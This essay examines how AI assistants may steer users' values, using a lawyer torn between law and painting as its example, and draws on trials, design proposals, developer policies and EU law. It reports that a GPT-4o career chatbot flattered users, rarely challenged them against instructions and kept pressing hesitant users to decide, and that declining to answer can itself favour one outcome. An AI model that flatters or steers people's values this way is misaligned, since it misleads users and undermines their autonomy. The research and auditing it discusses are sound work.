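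Researchers could detect some unintended steering by generating their own transcripts. They might send an assistant Ana's message a hundred times and count how often it blames burnout, then do the same with a message from an exhausted painter who has wanted to practise law since art school. If the assistant tended to call Ana's wish a symptom and the painter's a sensible ambition, it would be favouring law, even if each reply seemed fair by itself. Equal treatment wouldn't rule out steering, because an assistant could blame burnout for both wishes and push everyone towards staying in their current careers.

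## How should an assistant answer when asked which desire to trust?

Before Ana asks her question, a developer has to decide how an assistant should answer it. The developer can choose from at least four policies. The replies below are invented, and each uses only what Ana has already said.

| Policy | Reply to Ana |
|---|---|
| Give a verdict | "This is burnout. You've just finished a long trial and you're sleeping badly, and exhausted people often want to escape. Put the idea aside and rest." |
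| Decline | "I can't tell you which of your wishes to trust. That's a personal decision, and a friend or a therapist might help you think it through." |
| Ask questions | "Were you this tired when the wish came back in other years? What would an ordinary Tuesday as a painter look like? What would you miss about the law?" |
| Give an opinion with its grounds and the case against | "I'd take the wish seriously, because it has come back for most of your life and one hard trial wouldn't explain that. But it may come back whenever you're worn out, and I'm hearing about it in a bad month. If it fades once you've rested, I was probably wrong." |

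The verdict is the easiest reply to act on, and it may be right. But Ana can't tell from it that the same facts would have supported the opposite answer, or what would show that the verdict was wrong.

Declining to answer can favor one desire over another, because someone who gets no help will often carry on as before. For Ana, a tired lawyer, that means staying at her firm. She might also take the reply as approval of whatever she was already leaning towards. Cheng and colleagues report that people often interpreted neutral replies this way.

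An assistant that asks questions lets the user reach her own conclusion, but it still chooses what she thinks about. Asking her to picture an ordinary Tuesday may reduce her enthusiasm for painting, while asking her to picture her first exhibition would probably increase it. Rahman and colleagues found that even chatbots told to recommend nothing shifted people's value priorities.

Ana learns which way the assistant leans only if it gives its opinion, and she can then check its reasons. But she may keep the first view she hears, and the case against it may mainly make the assistant seem fair. Knowing which way it leans may not protect her much, since warning people about a biased writing assistant did not meaningfully change its influence.

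### Steering people with questions

Counsellors have long used questions to steer people. The psychologist William Miller described motivational interviewing in 1983 as a way to help problem drinkers who were unsure about changing, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. The counsellor avoids arguing. When a client says he hates missing his daughter's matches because of hangovers, the counsellor asks him to say more, but when he says drinking relaxes him, the counsellor only acknowledges it. The client makes the case for change in his own words, although the counsellor decided in advance to steer him that way.

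A 2023 Cochrane review of 93 studies concluded that the method may reduce substance use for a short time compared with no treatment, but may make little or no difference compared with usual treatment. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that how firmly clients state a commitment in these sessions predicts whether they later act on it.

Steering is easier to defend with the drinking client than with Ana. He has usually come for help with his drinking, and heavy drinking damages his health whatever he thinks of it. Miller and Rollnick advise counsellors to stay neutral when they have no such reason to favour one outcome, as when someone is deciding whether to donate a kidney. Ana's choice is more like the kidney decision. If an assistant asked her to say more whenever she mentioned painting and moved on whenever she mentioned the law,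 it would be steering her without a similar justification. She might not notice, because she would have given all the reasons herself.

Even balanced questions can have an effect. Miller and Gary Rose concluded in a 2015 review that asking undecided people to go through the pros and cons equally tends to lower their commitment to change. That would be bad for a drinker but not necessarily for Ana.

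### A chatbot against a journal

Nepal and colleagues examined a randomised trial that is unusually close to Ana's situation. Young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or by answering nearly identical questions in an online journal. The trial ran first with 165 students and then with a national sample, 224 of whom finished.

In the larger study, chatbot users ended up less committed to their career plans than journal users, with more doubts and a weaker sense of purpose. These differences were small (standardised coefficients of 0.04 to 0.08). Chatbot users were also more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of options. The programme aimed to help people commit as well as explore, so by that standard the lower commitment counts against the chatbot, though it could be an improvement for someone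 about to settle on a career too early.

To find out why the results differed, the researchers analysed all 17,930 turns of conversation from both studies. The chatbot had followed easy-to-check rules, such as a limit on reply length. But it praised people in half of its turns and almost never challenged them, even though it had been instructed not to flatter them and to challenge them gently.

Flattery wasn't linked to any outcome, but pressing people to decide was. The journal asked for each decision once, while the chatbot asked again when people hesitated, and the people it pressed most reported the most doubt at the end. This doesn't show that the pressure caused the doubt, because people who were already unsure may have hesitated more and so been asked more often. Still, the researchers' advice that a chatbot should accept it when someone declines to decide would be easy to follow.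 If Ana answers a question with "I don't know yet", the assistant can accept that and not ask again.

### Designs for better help

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a more demanding kind of questioning in 2020. They objected to systems that would apply a person's values for them, because the person would learn little from following their answers. Their Socratic assistant would supply relevant facts, ask what people mean by unclear words, point out gaps in their reasoning and remind them of their own limitations. To bring out an assumption left unstated in the burnout reply, it might ask Ana, "If a wish that comes from tiredness doesn't count, does your wish to stay count when it's strongest just after a win?"

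Lara and Deckers made a philosophical argument and didn't test a working system. The career trial suggests one practical obstacle, since a model may not challenge people even when told to. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

Another approach is to change the assistant's role. Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving people and AI systems separate tasks, so that people aren't left correcting the AI's work. They cite a study of breast cancer screening in which one radiologist and one AI system examined scans independently, and patients had further tests if either flagged a scan. This method detected cancer better than the usual two radiologists. By contrast, in a study of consultants, the quality of problem-solving fell by 23% when a language model wrote the first draft.

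Ana could work independently too, by writing down which way she leans and why before she reads the assistant's view. That record would help her notice if her view changed. But if she and the assistant disagreed, no further test could show which of them was right.

Buijsman and colleagues also recommend warning signals they call defeaters, which give the user a reason to doubt the system or draw a different conclusion. One of their examples is software that flags patients who may be addicted to opioids. It can count painkillers bought for a pet, so a note that a vet prescribed them would help doctors. Ana might benefit from a note saying, "You've only talked to me about this after difficult trials." It might help her even more to know that the assistant attributes most wishes like hers to burnout, but the developer would first have to measure that.

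Their third recommendation is "positive friction", a deliberate interruption that prompts people to reflect. They would combine it with systems that adapt to each user's values. The two could conflict, because an assistant that adapts closely to Ana's current values may give her fewer reasons to question those values. Buijsman and colleagues say that the warning signals still lack evidence and that the effects of friction need more study.

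A structured interview has had more testing. In 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman developed one called Moral Graph Elicitation to find out which values should guide ChatGPT. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. In an interview with a language model, people say how ChatGPT should respond in a difficult case, such as a Christian girl considering an abortion, and then what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. The method counts something as a value only if people use it to choose and don't want it merely as a means to something else.

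Some people first wanted ChatGPT to say something like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they considered, for example, whether the girl could consult trusted mentors. Participants then judged whether following one value instead of another in that situation would make a person wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a graph to identify the values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

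That figure is high for such a divisive subject, but it measures whether people thought the process was fair, not whether the interview uncovered values they already held. The questions may have helped create the answers, and people could sincerely approve of the result either way. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to interviewers with different leanings and asking them again a few weeks later.

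The method was also designed to guide how an AI system treats everyone, whereas Ana wants to understand herself. The same kind of interview might still help her. If she values painting for making something nobody asked for, and law for having people rely on her, she may find that she doesn't have to choose between the two desires as she first described them.

Edelman and colleagues want future assistants to act as "value-stewardship agents". Such an agent would keep a structured record of a user's values that the user could inspect and dispute, and would help with immediate goals without eroding their other values. If someone said they wanted to live healthily, it might ask whether they cared about feeling energetic and enjoying exercise or about improving their test results. Ana could find and delete a note in her record that she puts financial security first. The proposal is still mostly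 theoretical. Ana would most need to know whether the agent was giving her real moral help or subtly manipulating her, and how to tell is one of the proposal's open questions.

### What developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their assistants should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. It says Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is trying to influence someone, it should treat that as a warning sign of manipulation.

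That check makes sense for deliberate influence. But an assistant might attribute too many wishes to burnout without being designed to, and it would then have nothing to feel uncomfortable about.

Anthropic also accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. This test works well for someone who wants a piece of code and doesn't want to learn programming, but less well for Ana, because she is relying on the assistant to help her reflect.

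OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the new version keeps the 2025 version's commitment not to allow OpenAI's models to be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy.

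In a new Model Spec passage that bears directly on Ana's question, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. The model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. It can raise these points, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one they have already made.

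OpenAI gives the example of a user who might regret sending an angry email. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. This seems fair for the email, since most people would be glad to have paused before sending it. OpenAI also mentions a choice that seems harder in the moment but better serves the user's deeper commitments, but Ana could describe either resigning or staying that way.

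Both companies' rules discourage the flat verdict and allow the questions and the reasoned opinion. But they leave a lot open, so an assistant could follow both documents and still emphasise either Ana's exhaustion or her long history of wanting to paint.

Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude's replies might not always match the document's ideals. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec.

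### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI systems. It covers systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article separately bans systems that distort behaviour in harmful ways by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

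A company can't escape the ban just by saying it meant no harm. The article covers techniques that have the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, and the Act's preamble states that intent to cause significant harm isn't necessary.

An unintended shift in someone's values could still fall outside the ban for several reasons. If training happened to produce an assistant that favours the burnout explanation, a court might not consider its technique purposefully manipulative. Ana can read every word of the reply, which makes it hard to call subliminal. If she knows all the relevant facts, the assistant has changed how she weighs them without obviously impairing her ability to make an informed decision. And if she disowns her wish to paint but keeps going to work as before, her behaviour hasn't changed.

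Harm would also be hard to prove. A court can add up the money someone lost in a scam, but it would have to compare two possible lives to decide whether Ana was harmed by staying at the firm. The ban is therefore better suited to an assistant that frightens people into buying something than to one that gradually changes what they consider worth wanting.

### When the desire is a compulsion

The case for telling a user which desire to trust is strongest when one of the desires is a compulsion. Suppose Peter has lost his savings to online betting and has closed his accounts twice. One night, he tells an assistant that taking risks is simply who he is, and asks whether he should stop fighting it. If the assistant says that only he can decide, it leaves him alone with the urge, perhaps when nobody else is awake. Helping him explore what he loves about risk could be even worse.

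Peter showed what he thought of his gambling when he closed his accounts. He could have changed his mind since then, as he is entitled to do. But waiting until the morning would do him little harm, while another bet could cost him his rent. The assistant could therefore tell him not to bet tonight and remind him why he closed the accounts. This advice would be based on the clear risks of another bet, so the assistant could give it without claiming to know who he really is, and leave that question for a calmer day.

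The case against judging is also strong, because respected authorities have been badly wrong about which desires are symptoms. The American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. An assistant trained on the medical writing of the 1950s could have told millions of gay people, kindly and with references, that their desires were an illness to overcome. Many would have agreed, which would have seemed to confirm the diagnosis.

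A human counsellor who makes such a mistake harms their own clients, and those clients may find another counsellor who disagrees. If one company's assistant makes it, everyone who asks may get the same answer. OpenAI gives a related reason for caution in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. It says it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom and doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own.

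But refusing to take a view is also a policy that one company applies to many people. If an assistant refused whenever someone like Peter asked, the refusals could do harm on the same scale, and the developer would be responsible for that harm too.

It seems reasonable for an assistant to take a firm position when two conditions hold. The harm must be evident without assuming that the desire is bad, and the person must already have tried to resist the desire. Peter meets both, because anyone can count his debts and he has already tried to stop. The claim that gay people were ill failed the first condition, since much of their suffering came from other people's condemnation. The second condition alone would not have protected them, because many had tried hard to change.

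Ana meets neither condition. An assistant can still tell her how burnout affects people, suggest ways to find out whether her wish depends on it, and offer an opinion if she asks. But the assistant has no good grounds for telling her to disown the wish.

These conditions don't settle every case. If someone asks about a love affair, a strict diet or a religious calling, it is harder to say what counts as harm, and their earlier efforts may have reflected pressure from others. In those cases, the reasoned opinion at least lets the user see where the assistant is using its own judgement.

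### Auditing the effect

An auditor could start by checking whether an assistant follows its developer's rules. In March 2026, OpenAI published a set of tests for this, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. *SpecEval* (2025) presents a way to check models against their developers' published rules, and points to significant gaps between those rules and how models behave. For example, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o broke OpenAI's rules.

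Rules about manner are the hardest to check. The career chatbot's failure to challenge people went unnoticed because a reply that lacks a challenge looks perfectly normal. Nepal and colleagues therefore advise developers to write rules that someone can verify from a transcript, and then to verify them. "Respect the user's autonomy" could become a few narrower rules:

- Ask which way the user leans before giving an opinion.
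- Include at least one consideration against that opinion.
- Say what later evidence would count against it.
- Don't ask for a decision again after the user has declined to make one.

An assistant could obey all four and still attribute nearly everyone's ambitions to burnout, so an auditor would also have to measure which way its replies lean. Suppose that in the test with Ana and the exhausted painter, the assistant blames burnout in 70 of 100 replies to Ana but only 40 of 100 to the painter. The gap is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of only 5 points, the auditor would need about 1,600 replies to each message. Software can collect that many at little expense.

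To measure how much these replies affect people, the auditor would then need the missing experiment on endorsement. It might find, for example, that people who receive the burnout reply endorse their wish 10 points less, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who receive the alternative. If the assistant gives the burnout reply 30 percentage points more often to lawyers than to painters, the difference in treatment would lower lawyers' endorsement by an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. Even if the average effect is that small, the reply could have decided the matter for some people.

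Real conversations are longer and messier than test messages, so an audit should also include usage data. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), its summary of a study by Sharma and colleagues, shows that developers can do this on a large scale. Developers could use the same approach to track how often each new version of an assistant describes a wish as a symptom or as a calling, and whether users adopt that description later in the conversation. Outside researchers would also need access to the data, because a developer has little reason to publicise an influence that its users like.

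None of these measurements would show how often an assistant should blame burnout, because some tired lawyers are just burned out. Developers could still publish the results. If Ana knew that an assistant told seven in ten people who wrote to it as she did that they were burned out, she could start to discount its reply as she does her sister's advice.
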